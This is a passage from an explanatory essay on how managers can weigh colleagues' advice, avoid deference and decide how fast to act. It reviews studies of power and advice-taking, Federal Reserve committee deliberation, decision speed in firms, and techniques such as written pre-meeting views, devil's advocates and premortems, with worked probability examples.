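Some managers see their power as a chance to get things done, and others see it as a duty to take care of the people they manage. De Wit, Scheepers and colleagues (2017) compared people with these two views in *Whether Power Holders Construe Their Power as Responsibility or Opportunity*.

They first asked 49 supervisors how they saw their power, and asked the supervisors' subordinates how open they were to advice. Among supervisors who felt powerful, those who saw their power as a responsibility were rated as more open to advice. Among those who felt less powerful, seeing power this way made no difference. Feeling powerful had no overall link with taking advice, so the survey did not replicate See and colleagues' finding. But with 49 supervisors and a dozen variables, the analysis could easily have missed a weak link, and the results it did find are fragile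 too.

The second study is stronger because its participants held power at work and the researchers assigned them to groups at random. The 217 participants in Chile and the Netherlands first estimated prices, such as the cost of a luxury holiday. One group then described a situation at work in which their power had felt like a responsibility, another described one in which it had given them opportunities, and a third described their last working day. All of them then saw an expert's estimates. About two-thirds of the responsibility group gave the expert's estimates more weight than the average person in the opportunity group did. The responsibility group also gave them more weight than the group that described their last working day, but that difference could be due to chance.

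In the third study, 75 people, mostly students, each became the captain of a two-person team after hearing that they had done better than their partner on a practice task. That resembles the manager's position, although the researchers had made up the result. Captains who read that the role was a responsibility gave their partner's advice more weight than those who read that it was an opportunity. Both groups were equally confident in their own estimates, but the responsibility group thought the advice was more valuable.

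See and colleagues attributed the effect of power partly to confidence, but De Wit and colleagues found no sign that confidence played a role. If De Wit and colleagues are right, a manager may not need to feel less sure of herself to listen better. Before a meeting, she could remind herself who will be hurt if the launch fails. This is easy to try, though nobody has tested whether the effect lasts more than a few minutes.

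### Leaders who talk and teams that don't

A leader can also lose information by leaving others no room to speak. Tost, Gino and Larrick ran three team experiments on this for *When Power Makes Others Speechless* (2013). Many Co-Authors lists all three as studies by Gino, so the same caution applies.

In the first experiment, 20 teams of students took part in a simulated climb of Mount Everest. Each member held different information about things like the weather, supplies and health. Half of the team leaders had written about a time when they had power, and the others had written nothing. Team members estimated that the leaders who had written about power did 33% of the talking, while the other leaders did 19%, about an equal share in a team of five. Teams whose leaders had written about power reached 59% of their goals, compared with 76% for the other teams.

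In the second experiment, 48 teams of three tried to solve a murder mystery. All three members had the same 45 clues, but each also had two or three that nobody else had, and a team was unlikely to identify the murderer without pooling them. In some teams one person wore a "LEADER" name tag. When the leader had written about having power, 3 of 12 teams found the murderer, compared with 9 of 12 when the leader had written about a trip to the supermarket. In teams without a name tag, the writing topic made little difference. The researchers conclude that people will let someone dominate a discussion if that person has a title, but not otherwise.

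In the third experiment, teams of four had to choose the best of three candidates for a finance job. None of the nine teams whose leader had written about power chose correctly, compared with five of the nine whose leader had not. In other teams, the leader also read a short note saying that every member had something unique to contribute. At least half of those teams chose correctly, whether or not the leader had written about power.

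These numbers are small, and a few teams going the other way would have changed the result. Silence also did more harm in these tasks than it does in most meetings, because the researchers made the answer depend on facts that only one person knew. A talkative leader would do less damage when everyone has read the same report.

### Advisers who lean towards the person they advise

Even when the manager asks for a colleague's opinion and listens to it, the colleague may have shifted it towards hers. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do we advise as one likes?*, tested this with an investment game. Participants saw photographs of properties with a price that was 20% above or below the true one. For each property, they advised another player on whether the true price was higher or lower than the one shown, and how much to bet. They gave advice once on their own and again after seeing the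 other player's opinion. The other player did not exist, and a computer set the opinions so that half contradicted the participant's first answer.

Advisers often changed their advice to match the other player. In the table, a figure of 4 means the odds of switching were four times as high when the other player disagreed as when that player agreed.

| | Other player was right | Other player was wrong |
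|---|---|---|
| First study, 73 people, paid according to the other player's rating of them | 10 | 4 |
| Second study, 62 people, paid for accurate advice | 6 | 2 |

The advisers moved more towards correct opinions than towards wrong ones, so they were not blindly agreeable. Some movement is also reasonable, because another person's opinion is evidence, and most participants probably knew little about property. But people who wanted to please would move in the same direction as people who had learned something.

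The researchers used a third round of the second study to separate persuasion from the wish to fit in. The advisers judged the same properties again without seeing the other player's opinions. Some were told they were advising the same player as before, and others that they had a new one. If the advisers had only been persuaded, both groups would have kept their changed answers equally often. Those with a new player were less likely to keep them, so part of the shift was a wish to fit in with a particular person.

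In two further studies with 211 people, the other player accepted or rejected each piece of advice. Sometimes this player preferred advice that matched their own opinion and sometimes advice that didn't, and the advisers learned to give whichever kind was accepted. So a manager who only acts on advice she agrees with may teach her colleagues to agree with her. If she makes a show of welcoming objections, she may get more of them, though not necessarily better ones.

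The other player in these studies could, at most, give the adviser a small bonus. A colleague who wants a promotion has more reason to please the person he advises. But he also knows more about the product than a student knows about house prices, so he may hold on to his view more firmly.

### Agreement and deferral look the same

The minutes of a meeting look the same whether a colleague deferred to the manager or examined the proposal and reached the same conclusion.

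Suppose that her colleague, who is right 80% of the time and independent of her, still disagrees with 26 of her 100 decisions but now speaks up about only half of them. She then hears 13 objections. She is still right in 69% of the disputes she hears about, so her log of disagreements looks normal. But the decisions that nobody disputed, which she feels safest about, now contain about 6 mistakes instead of 2, so she is right on 93% of them instead of 97%.

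The extra mistakes would eventually show up in her log, but if her accuracy and the kind of decision haven't changed, a drop in objections is an earlier warning. The drop could also mean that her colleague has started to think like her, which would make his agreement worth less for a different reason.

### A committee whose words are on record

Most committees leave little record of who deferred to whom. The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates for the US central bank, is an exception. In *Committee Decisions on Monetary Policy* (2005), the economists Chappell, McGregor and Vermilyea used detailed records of its meetings to work out which interest rate each member wanted. They estimated that Arthur Burns, who chaired the committee for most of the 1970s, had a weight of 40% to 50% in its decisions, although he had only one of its twelve votes, or about 8%.

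That figure does not prove that the other members deferred. Burns may have persuaded them with good arguments, or proposed rates he knew most of them would accept. Even so, a committee in which one person carries nearly half the weight is less protected from that person's mistakes than its size suggests.

In 1993, members of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) learned that staff had been keeping word-for-word transcripts of their meetings, which the Federal Reserve then began publishing after a five-year delay. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) uses software to compare what members said before and after the discovery. It focuses on newer members, who had more of a reputation to build. These members came to meetings better prepared and brought more data, but they took less part in the back-and-forth over what to do. The researchers judged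 that the gain in preparation outweighed the loss of debate, because the newer members' remarks had more influence on later discussion than before.

If the manager circulates detailed minutes, junior staff may both prepare more and argue less. Arguing less matters more when she already has the facts and needs someone to challenge her conclusion.

*Leadership in Groups* (Blinder and Morgan, 2008) tested whether groups make better decisions with a leader. Students set interest rates for a simulated economy, alone and in groups of four or eight, and some groups had a designated leader. Groups did better than individuals, but those with a leader did neither better nor noticeably worse than those without one. A student who leads a group for an hour has little power over the other members' careers, so they had little reason to keep quiet.

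The research on the Federal Reserve did not sort members by how often they had been right, so it can't show whether committees defer more to people with good records. The closest evidence comes from the pairs who judged visual displays together, where the better judge had too little influence. But neither person in those pairs was in charge, and someone whose good record has also made them chair may have more influence than the record justifies.

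### What five echoes are worth

In a hypothetical committee, the chair is right 90% of the time, five other members are each right 80% of the time, and everyone's mistakes are independent. If all five examine a proposal for themselves and agree with the chair, each multiplies the odds that she is right by 4, raising them from 9:1 to more than 9,000:1. If all five just repeat what she said, the vote is still unanimous, but her odds stay at 9:1.

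If the members speak honestly, the chair does best to follow her own view unless at least four of the five object. The table shows how often the committee is right under that rule.

| What the five members do | Right decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always repeat the chair's view | 90 |
| Each repeats it half the time and otherwise gives their own | 91 |
| Always give their own view | 97 |

When the members defer half the time, the committee loses almost all of its value, because four of them rarely object at once. If the chair knew about the deferral, she could change her mind after three objections instead, but the committee would still be right only 92% of the time, because she can't recover views that nobody expressed. Without her, a simple majority of five independent members would be right 94% of the time.

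Members of a real committee make some of the same mistakes, so honest votes would help it less than they help this one. The chair also needs to hear the votes before she gives her own view, or she can't tell which are independent. A later section covers ways to arrange that.

### When deferral is right

Members should sometimes defer, because a majority vote can be less accurate than the best member deciding alone. Suppose the chair is right 90% of the time and shares the decision with two newcomers who are each right 55% of the time. A majority vote among the three will be right only about 75% of the time, so the newcomers would do better to leave the decision to her. If the newcomers are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 93% of the time, which is better than the chair alone. The vote and the chair are equally accurate when the newcomers are each right 75% of the time.

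The same calculation can give a different result for a different question. A newcomer who is right 55% of the time about launches may be the only person in the room who has worked with the supplier. In that case, the chair should defer to the newcomer on whether the supplier will deliver on time.

Deferring to the chair also does no harm when a member has no evidence the chair hasn't already considered, or always makes the same mistakes she does. Someone has to make the final decision when a group can't agree or has no time for discussion. A team that keeps reopening a decision after the chair has made it loses time without learning anything new.

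A committee member can go along with a decision and still say what he thinks of it. When the manager's colleague privately disagrees with her, he should conclude from their records that she has about a 69% chance of being right. So it is reasonable for him to support the launch, but if he also keeps his doubts to himself because she is probably right, she will go on believing that her chance is at least 90%. He could say, "I think the lid will fail, but you're right about these things more often than I am, so go ahead." The manager then has his evidence, and the launch can still go ahead on time.

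## Choosing how fast to decide: the gains and costs of quick decisions

The manager approved the launch the same day her colleague objected, though she could have waited a week and asked other people. Whether she decided too quickly depends on how much harm the delay would have done and how likely it was to change her mind. Studies of fast and slow companies have produced conflicting results on whether quick decisions are better, seemingly in part because mistakes do far more damage to some companies than to others.

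### Fast companies that used more information

Eisenhardt (1989), in *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments*, compared eight microcomputer firms in an industry changing so quickly that information was often out of date. Her team interviewed every top manager at the firms and reconstructed one or two major decisions at each, such as whether to develop a new product.

| | Four fast firms | Four slow firms |
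|---|---|---|
| Time taken per decision | 1.5 to 4 months | 6 to 18 months |
| Options considered | 2 to 4, side by side | 2, usually one after the other |
| Regular operations meetings per week | 2 or 3 | 0 to 2 |
| Experienced adviser close to the chief executive | At all four | At none |

Eisenhardt found that fast teams used more information and considered more options than slow ones, and that concentrating power made no consistent difference to speed. Earlier researchers had argued that executives speed up a decision by gathering less information, considering fewer options or leaving the choice to one powerful person.

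The fast teams could use more information because they already tracked orders, cash, stock and engineering deadlines every day or week. They relied less on long-range forecasts. Executives at Omicron, one of the slow firms (all the firms' names are invented), spent about six months forecasting technical trends.

Considering several options at once also saved time. When Zap was running short of cash, its executives negotiated with several possible partners while arranging bank credit and preparing to sell shares to the public. Their preferred partner pulled out, and the chief executive quickly made a deal with the second choice. Presidential's executives spent nine months on a single option. When it collapsed, they needed another five months to find a new one.

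The chief executives of the fast firms asked the whole team for advice but relied most on one or two experienced people. When the team could not agree, the chief executive decided, often with the executive whose department the decision affected most. Presidential's team waited for everyone to agree, and one executive complained that this gave every member a veto.

The slow firms were not necessarily more careful. Alpha's chief executive spent most of a year working alone on one product idea, which his team rejected. With the annual meeting less than a month away, he then quickly picked a different product without consulting anyone.

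In the year after the study, sales rose by 50% at Zap and Triumph and by 500% at Promise, a very small firm. Among the firms that decided slowly, Neutron went bankrupt and Presidential's sales fell by 30%. Omicron replaced its hesitant chief executive with a more decisive one, and its sales rose by 50%. Eisenhardt calls this evidence tenuous because many things affect a firm's performance. She also warns that snap decisions by an impulsive chief executive could be fatal.

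Larger studies partly support her. Judge and Miller (1991) also found that firms decided faster when they considered many options at once, but speed was associated with better performance only in fast-changing industries. Baum and Wally (2003), in *Strategic decision speed and firm performance*, collected data from 318 chief executives between 1996 and 2000 and found that faster decisions predicted later growth and profit.

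### Fast companies that failed

*Managerial determinants of decision speed in new ventures* (Forbes, 2005) surveyed 98 internet start-ups and found that those that decided quickly were more likely to close. Older founders and those who had started companies before decided faster, so inexperience doesn't obviously explain the closures. Forbes treats the result as exploratory. Closing may sometimes be a good decision, since founders who decide quickly may also be quicker to shut down a business with no future.

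Perlow, Okhuysen and Repenning (2002) followed a company that fell into what they called a *speed trap*. Its decisions came faster and faster until it went bankrupt. According to Dykes, Hughes-Morgan and colleagues (2019), in *Organizational speed as a dynamic capability*, a firm in this trap unintentionally reinforces its own habit of deciding quickly, and the quality of its decisions suffers.

The manager could get into a simple version of this cycle. She rushes a launch, the product has faults, and fixing them takes the time she had set aside for her next decision. She rushes that decision too, and it produces more faults. She may feel decisive throughout because she always has another urgent problem to settle.

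### Where firms can afford a mistake

Shepherd, Mooi and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast*, suggest that earlier results conflict because researchers paid too little attention to how rich in resources and opportunities a firm's environment was. They studied one recent major decision at each of 117 British firms with 50 to 500 employees. Nearly half of the decisions were marketing investments, such as support for a new product. At each firm, one senior manager rated how quickly the team had decided and described the firm's environment, and a second rated how good the decision had turned out to be.

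Across all the firms, speed made little difference to the ratings. It mattered in some environments, however.

| Pace of change | Rich in resources | Poor in resources |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Faster decisions rated better | Faster decisions rated worse |
| Average | Faster decisions rated better | No clear difference |
| Slow | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Shepherd and colleagues argue that a firm with plenty of resources can act on an opportunity and repair the damage if it goes wrong, while a firm with few resources may get only one attempt, and its rivals can learn from its mistakes. They did not measure whether firms corrected their mistakes. But to measure how rich the environment was, they asked managers three questions, including whether a false step could ruin the company. So the table partly shows that quick decisions turn out worse where mistakes do more damage.

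If the pace of change and the level of resources were unrelated, only about three of the 117 firms would be in environments with far faster change and far fewer resources than average. The result for fast-changing, poor environments therefore depends heavily on a statistical model fitted to the other firms, and should be read with caution.

Shepherd, Mooi and colleagues later studied how teams could decide both quickly and well, in *Fast and high-quality decision-making* (2023). They looked at *behavioural integration*, the extent to which senior managers share information, help with each other's work and make decisions together. More integrated teams got higher ratings for both speed and quality. When it was unclear what to do or what information to collect, less integrated teams made worse decisions than usual, while the decisions of highly integrated teams stayed about as good.

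The researchers think that integrated teams waste less time on office politics and misunderstandings. Their example is a car parts supplier whose managers found that they meant different things by "profit". Sales meant the margin before overheads, production meant the margin after running costs, and finance was thinking about cash. People who talk constantly would probably discover such a difference before an important meeting.

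The later paper appears to use the same 117 decisions as the earlier one, so it does not independently confirm the earlier results. The researchers also averaged both managers' ratings of teamwork, speed and quality. A manager pleased with how a decision turned out may remember the team as having worked well together and moved quickly.

### What the studies can't rule out

In both papers, managers rated their own firms' decisions after seeing the results. One statement used to measure speed was that the team had taken too long compared with its rivals, and managers may well agree with that more readily after a failure than after a success. In the earlier paper, Shepherd and colleagues had a second manager rate quality, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because both managers knew how the decision had turned out.

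Success may also make firms faster. Sales were already rising at all four of Eisenhardt's fast firms when she studied them, and were flat or falling at the slow ones. Deciding where to invest is easier when there is money to spend and nobody is fighting over cuts. But two of the fast firms were losing money at the time, so this can't be the whole explanation.

Baum and Wally found that fast decisions came before growth and profit, which makes it less likely that growth and profit caused the speed. A third factor could still produce both. *Personal and Structural Determinants of the Pace of Strategic Decision-Making* (Wally and Baum, 1994), an earlier study of 151 firms, found that chief executives who decided faster tended to have higher cognitive ability and more tolerance for risk. If able people decide faster and also run better companies, a less able person who copies their speed may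 gain nothing.

Failed firms can also drop out of the data. Suppose 100 fast firms and 100 slow firms start with the same value. Thirty of the fast firms fail, and the other 70 grow by 20%. Ten of the slow firms fail, and the other 90 grow by 10%. A survey of the survivors will show fast firms growing twice as quickly. But if failures count as total losses, the fast group has lost 16% of its value and the slow group 1%. This may partly explain why Forbes, who looked at closures, linked speed to worse outcomes, while studies of growth and profit linked it to better ones.

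### What can go wrong in a quick decision

The most obvious drawback of deciding quickly is missed information. *The effects of time pressure on managerial decision making* (2017) cites laboratory research showing that time pressure often harms both people's decision-making and the results. In the later paper by Shepherd and colleagues, teams that collected and analysed more information made better decisions and took somewhat longer, once the researchers allowed for other differences.

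Eisenhardt's fast firms avoided much of this problem by collecting information before they needed it. A manager who already knows last week's returns and the supplier's delivery record may need only an afternoon to decide whether to approve a travel mug, when someone else would need a month. If she approves it in an afternoon without knowing either, she is guessing. The time each decision took would not show which one was informed.

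People may also have to repair or redo quick decisions later. Stanford eCorner's *Speed Versus Long-Term Success [Explicit]* (2024) is a talk by the Stanford professors Bob Sutton and Huggy Rao. Rao describes an analysis in which San Francisco Bay Area start-ups that emphasised speed more in their public statements reached a $1 billion valuation sooner. But those that got there sooner were more likely to face lawsuits two years later.

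Rao thinks people in a hurry cut corners and approve bad behaviour. He cites an experiment in which people under time pressure lied more about themselves. He gives no figures for either claim. A company that becomes valuable quickly may also attract more lawsuits because it has more money to pay out.

Slow firms redo their decisions too. Omicron's executives spent a year deciding whether to change strategy without seriously considering what the new one should be, then took six more months to choose it. First Round Review's *Speed as a Habit*, an article on an investment firm's website, says companies waste enormous amounts of time making and remaking decisions, but it offers no data. None of the research described here compared how often managers had to redo quick and slow decisions.

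The manager can estimate how much rework would justify more consultation. As shown below, consulting two independent advisers who are each right 80% of the time would prevent 2.8 of her mistakes in every 100 decisions. If asking them about a decision takes two working days in total, counting everyone's time, it saves time overall when a mistake takes more than about 71 working days to repair. A failed product that occupies five people for three weeks takes 75 working days.

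People may also put less effort into carrying out a decision that was made quickly without their input. Shepherd and colleagues argue that building agreement takes time and that fast decisions can leave people less committed to carrying them out, but they did not measure commitment. In the fast-deciding firms Eisenhardt studied, executives mostly wanted a say and were content to let someone else choose. So any loss of commitment may come from leaving people out, which a leader can avoid even when time is short.

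A small loss of commitment could matter more than a small gain in accuracy. If half-hearted work lowered a product's chance of success from 90% to 85%, and a failure cost $1,000,000, the lost commitment would cost $50,000 on average, more than the $28,000 two good advisers would be worth on the same decision. The five-point drop is an assumption, since these studies give no figure for it.

The last cost is that people stop objecting. Perlow spent 19 months studying Versity.com, an online education company that University of Michigan undergraduates started in 1999. According to the Harvard Gazette (2003), she found that people often keep quiet to protect relationships and get work done quickly, but that silence can have the opposite effect. The Christian Science Monitor's *The trouble with silence at work* reports that the company's leaders avoided honest conversations even about its core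 purpose. Perlow realized only near the end how much they had left unsaid, when she looked back at what people had told her in private.

Versity.com is probably also the company in the speed trap study, so the two accounts may describe a single failure. Many internet companies collapsed in those years, and nobody can tell whether more open arguments would have saved this one. Still, when people stop voicing disagreement, consulting them later is less useful. Suppose the manager's two advisers have learned that she is always in a hurry, and each now repeats her view half the time instead of giving their own. Asking them would prevent only 0.7 mistakes per 100 decisions instead of 2.8. If a mistake costs $1,000,000, their advice would be worth $7,000 per decision instead of $28,000.

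### What two more opinions are worth

Advice makes a yes-or-no decision more accurate only if it can change the answer. When the colleague who is right 80% of the time objects, the manager is still 69% likely to be right and should keep her answer. Asking him therefore does not make her more accurate, though he may help in other ways, such as showing her how to improve the product.

If two independent advisers with his record both object, she should switch. Out of 100 decisions, this would correct 6.4 of her mistakes and reverse 3.6 of her good decisions, so she would be right 92.8% of the time instead of 90%.

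The value of asking them is this 2.8-point gain multiplied by the cost of a mistake. Suppose waiting for their answers costs the company $5,000 in lost sales.

| | A mistake costs $50,000 | A mistake costs $1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of asking one adviser | $0 | $0 |
| Value of asking two advisers | $1,400 | $28,000 |
| Cost of the delay | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Net result of waiting for two | $3,600 loss | $23,000 gain |

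She should decide alone when a mistake costs $50,000 and wait when it costs $1,000,000. The two choices break even at about $179,000.

Her average accuracy hides which decisions need the advice. If she is well calibrated, she can use her confidence in each decision instead.

| How sure she is | Right after asking one adviser | Right after asking two |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80% | 86.4% |
| 90% | 90% | 92.8% |
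| 95% | 95% | 95% |

Suppose again that she is 95% sure of 80 decisions out of 100 and 70% sure of the other 20, and that each mistake costs $50,000. Asking two advisers about all 100 would prevent about 3.3 mistakes, worth $164,000, but the delays would cost $500,000. All of the benefit comes from the 20 decisions she is less sure of, so if she asks only about those, she still saves $164,000 and the delays cost $100,000, a net gain of $64,000.

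But the advisers may also find these decisions harder. If they are right on only 70% of them, asking is worth about $4,200 per decision, slightly less than the delay costs. A manager who can't tell her doubtful decisions from her safe ones has to consult on all of them or none, and she does better to consult on none when mistakes cost this little.

Asking one adviser is worthwhile when a failure loses much more than a success earns. Suppose that 90% of the products she wants to launch would succeed, that a success earns $200,000 and that a failure loses $1,000,000. A launch then makes sense only if its chance of success is above 83%. Products her colleague objects to have a 69% chance, so she should drop them. Over 100 proposals, she would give up 18 successes that would have earned $3.6 million and avoid 8 failures that would have lost $8 million. His opinion is therefore worth $44,000 per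 proposal, even though following it makes her right less often.

She can shorten the delay by asking both advisers on the same day rather than one after the other. First Round Review recommends first settling when the decision will be made, how much effort it deserves and who needs to contribute. A deadline set this way stops the consultation from dragging on, and the advisers know they have until Thursday to object.

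First Round Review also claims that the timing of a company's decisions matters much more than their content. In the example above, that is true only if mistakes are cheap, because a $5,000 delay is minor next to a $1,000,000 mistake.

### Decisions that can be undone

Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, argued for speed in his letters to the company's shareholders. In the letter for 2015, he compared some decisions to one-way doors, which are nearly impossible to go back through, and said people should make them slowly and after consultation. He wrote that most decisions are more like two-way doors, because the company can reverse them if they turn out badly, and that capable individuals or small groups should make these quickly. He thought large companies tend to use the slow process for both kinds.

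In his shareholder letter for 2016, Jeff Bezos wrote that people should probably make most decisions with about 70% of the information they wish they had, and that those who wait for 90% are usually too slow. Either way, he said, they need to be good at noticing and correcting bad decisions.

In *Speed and Tempo*, Blank (2009) similarly advises start-ups to move ten times as fast as large companies and to use facts from customers to catch and reverse wrong decisions. First Round Review also makes an exception for decisions that are hard to reverse or would do too much damage.

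The calculation for the two advisers supports treating reversible decisions differently from irreversible ones. Suppose a bad product costs $1,000,000 if the company sells it for two years but only $50,000 if the manager notices the problem and withdraws it in the first month. The same launch can fall in either column of the table, depending on how soon she notices. Deciding without the advisers is better only if she would catch more than about 86% of her bad launches in the first month. Decisions that could be reversed but usually aren't should therefore get nearly as much care as irreversible ones.

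This matters most for refusals. The manager can reverse a refusal by launching the product next year, but a refusal produces no results that would prompt her to reconsider. Her mistaken refusals may therefore last longer than her mistaken launches. Other decisions become harder to reverse over time. She can cancel a supplier's contract at little cost the day after she signs it, but perhaps not once the supplier has built a new factory.

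The 70% figure is harder to assess. It refers to the share of the information a person wants, not their chance of being right. Suppose the manager wants ten independent pieces of evidence about a product, each of which points the right way 70% of the time, and she goes with the majority.

| Pieces of evidence | Chance that she is right |
|---|---|
| 3 | 78% |
| 7 | 87% |
| 10 | 90% |

With all ten pieces of information, she tosses a coin if they split evenly. The last three pieces add less than 3 percentage points to her chance of being right. If getting them took another three weeks and each week of delay cost $5,000, waiting would be worthwhile only if a mistake cost more than about $550,000. So stopping at 70% of the information is sensible for most low-stakes decisions, if every piece is equally useful.

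Pieces of information are rarely equally useful. People tend to collect what is easy to get, and the missing 30% could include the one test that would settle the question. If six of the manager's seven reports are about demand for the travel mug and nobody has checked whether the lid leaks, she learns little by counting reports. A colleague who objects to the lid has pointed out what is missing. If she can test the lid in two days, she should do so before reading another report on demand.

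The research on companies fits the rule only loosely. The fast firms in Eisenhardt's study did well and used more information than the slow ones, so her results support collecting information earlier rather than accepting less of it. Shepherd and colleagues' findings fit the idea that speed helps where firms can recover from mistakes, but they measured the firm's surroundings, not whether each decision was reversible. No study described here compared a 70% threshold with any other.

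The success of one company, Amazon, is also weak evidence, because others may have followed the same rule and failed. Bezos acknowledged a version of this problem in the 2015 letter, writing that companies that habitually rush irreversible decisions go extinct before they get large.

Sutton describes how Waze, a navigation app that Google later bought, deliberately slowed down in its early days. People were downloading the app but not keeping it. Its chief executive, Noam Bardin, had just received $30 million from investors, who wanted him to hire quickly. He stopped product development for six weeks and hiring for much longer while the company worked out what was wrong. Bardin could have reversed any single product decision, but every new feature and employee would have made it harder to find out why people were leaving.

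## Collecting disagreement before the decision

Once the manager decides that a launch is worth some delay, she still has to get her colleagues' honest views and give them enough weight. A six-step procedure that fits into a half-hour meeting can help with both. Experiments support parts of it, and the rest comes from calculation and practitioners' advice.

### Step one: get written views before the leader speaks

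The manager states the question, such as whether the travel mug will cover its costs within two years. Each colleague writes down an answer before the group discusses the question, and she doesn't share her own view until everyone has answered.

The *Delphi method*, which the RAND Corporation invented to help with analysis during the Cold War, is a formal way to collect disagreement before a decision. Collins writes in *Improving deliberation* that participants state their opinions anonymously and independently, then see what the others wrote. They can repeat this over several rounds as they move towards an answer.

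Written answers help mainly because they reveal disagreements that the first speaker's opinion would otherwise hide. In 2006, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues gave 135 groups of three a problem they could solve only by pooling what each member knew. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong preference hardly ever solved it. Groups that began divided did significantly better, even when every member was wrong at the start, mainly because they discussed the problem more intensely. One dissenter helped as much as a three-way split. The researchers did not test written answers, but in an earlier experiment, pairs who wrote down their own estimates before talking were more accurate than pairs who started talking right away.

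This step usually fails because the leader reveals her view. If the manager asks "Is there any reason not to launch the mug?", everyone knows which answer she wants.

Anonymous answers protect junior staff, but they stop the decision maker from weighing each objection by the track record of the person who made it. If she is 90% confident, an objection from a colleague who is right 80% of the time should lower her confidence to 69%, while one from a colleague who is right 55% of the time should lower it only to 88%. Signed answers are more useful if people feel safe giving them.

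### Step two: write down the leader's own estimate

The manager needs to make her own estimate first, so that she can log it and see how far other people's views move her. But in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2011) found that people used advice better when they could not form their own opinion first.

Students estimated the calories in various foods with the help of five or six estimates from other students. Some knew which food they were judging. The others saw only a letter, such as "K", so they could rely only on the other students' estimates.

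| Average error, in calories | Knew the food | Saw only a letter |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: those who knew the food first wrote their own estimate | 76.2 | 66.0 |
| Experiment 2: nobody wrote a first estimate | 76.0 | 66.1 |
| Experiment 3: those who saw a letter learned the food afterwards and could revise | 78.2 | 63.9, then 66.2 |

In the first experiment, people who knew the food kept their first estimate unchanged 52.5% of the time. They had six opinions, including their own, but did only about as well as if they had averaged two of them chosen at random. A plain average of all six would have cut their error to about 55.

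People who knew the food did equally badly whether or not they had written down an estimate. The two figures come from separate experiments, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the harm comes from having an opinion rather than recording it. A manager who has already read the proposal has an opinion, so leaving her estimate unwritten probably won't help.

If she hasn't read the proposal, she could read her colleagues' sales forecasts and combine them before opening the product file, following the order used in the third experiment. Students who followed this order were more accurate than the others, both when they saw only a letter and after they learned which food it was. They felt less sure than the others at first, and about as sure once they knew the food.

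Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel say that holding back an opinion matters less when the decision maker knows more than the advisers. Even when she knows more than each of them, she can give their combined opinion too little weight. Suppose the manager's forecast is typically off by 1,000 units, five colleagues' forecasts are each typically off by 1,500, and all the errors are independent. The optimal weight on one colleague's forecast is 0.31, but the optimal weight on all five together is 0.69.

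| How she combines the six forecasts | Her typical error |
|---|---|
| Gives the five colleagues 0.31 between them | 720 |
| Takes a plain average of all six | 583 |
| Uses the optimal weights | 557 |

Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel report that people give a group of advisers about the same total weight whether there are two, four or eight of them. A decision maker can avoid this mistake by starting from the plain average and moving away from it only for a reason they can state.

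She may also discard the wrong forecasts. Yaniv and Milyavsky, in *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments*, found that people ignored the opinions furthest from their own. Dropping extreme opinions can improve accuracy, but people should drop those furthest from the group's consensus. If the manager always throws out the forecasts furthest from hers, she is using her own answer to judge the others. She should ask for the reasons behind an extreme forecast before dropping it, because the forecaster may know something nobody else does.

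Writing down a verdict may do more harm when the choice is between options. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel cite an experiment by Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt in which people who first chose one of three options made less use of what others told them. The manager might do better to write "90%" than "launch", since she can change a probability without reversing herself, though none of these studies tested this.

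### Step three: ask for reasons and probabilities

Each colleague also writes how likely the product is to cover its costs, and the main reason. A show of hands wouldn't distinguish a slight doubt from a strong one. If a well-calibrated colleague whose mistakes are independent of the manager's is 60% sure that the mug will fail, the manager's confidence that it will succeed should fall from 90% to 86%. If he is 95% sure, it should fall to 32%. She can use his estimates this way only if her log shows that he is about as accurate as he says.

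Colleagues' reasons for objecting help a manager see which objections are independent. If two colleagues object because they read the same customer complaint, she should count them as little more than one objection. Reasons also give her something to check, such as whether a product's lid leaks.

She may also use the reasons as an excuse to ignore the number, as people did in Minson's unpublished work when they thought a partner's reasons were poor. To guard against this, before she reads the reasons she can work out how far the probabilities alone should move her. These researchers did not test this precaution. The answers should stay face down until step five, for the reason given there.

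### Step four: look for what could go wrong

If nobody objects, the manager can ask someone to play *devil's advocate* by arguing against the plan. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth describes two experiments on this in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

In the first study, people in groups of four, separated by partitions, discussed compensation for an injured person by computer. All the participants favoured a low award. Each saw messages from three others, which the researchers had written in advance. In some groups, one of the three argued for a high award. Participants believed either that this was the person's real opinion or that the experimenter had asked the person to play devil's advocate. The arguments were identical in both cases.

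People who faced a dissenter they believed was sincere thought of more points of their own and considered both sides, while people who faced a devil's advocate thought of more arguments for the view they already held.

In the second experiment, groups discussed a management problem and then suggested solutions. Only people who faced a real dissenter suggested more solutions and more creative ones. A devil's advocate made no significant difference, even when everyone knew that she believed what she was arguing. Nemeth suggests that people respond differently to someone playing a part because they can't persuade that person to change position.

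The "real" dissenters were following a script too, so these experiments show the effect of believing that a dissenter is sincere. They also measured thoughts and ideas, not whether groups made better decisions. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, come closer to a real meeting. They put 201 employees and managers into groups of three and measured each group's bias towards seeking information that supported its favourite option. Real differences of opinion reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did.

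The manager should therefore look for someone who really disagrees. In 1983, the Catholic Church abolished its devil's advocate, who argued against candidates for sainthood. When it considered Mother Teresa, it heard instead from Christopher Hitchens, a writer who had called her a fraud. It rejected his argument, but Nemeth suspects that it examined the evidence better because of him.

A *premortem*, described in *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007), is another way to find problems. The leader tells the team to imagine that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends a few minutes writing down reasons for the failure, then each person reads out one reason at a time until the team has heard them all. In one session, a man who had said nothing in a long earlier meeting pointed out that a program would run too slowly on the laptops people used in the field. The developers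 already had a faster version but had been reluctant to mention it.

Unlike a devil's advocate exercise, a premortem has everyone look for problems, so people with real doubts can voice them without standing out. None of the studies described here compared premortems directly with real dissent.

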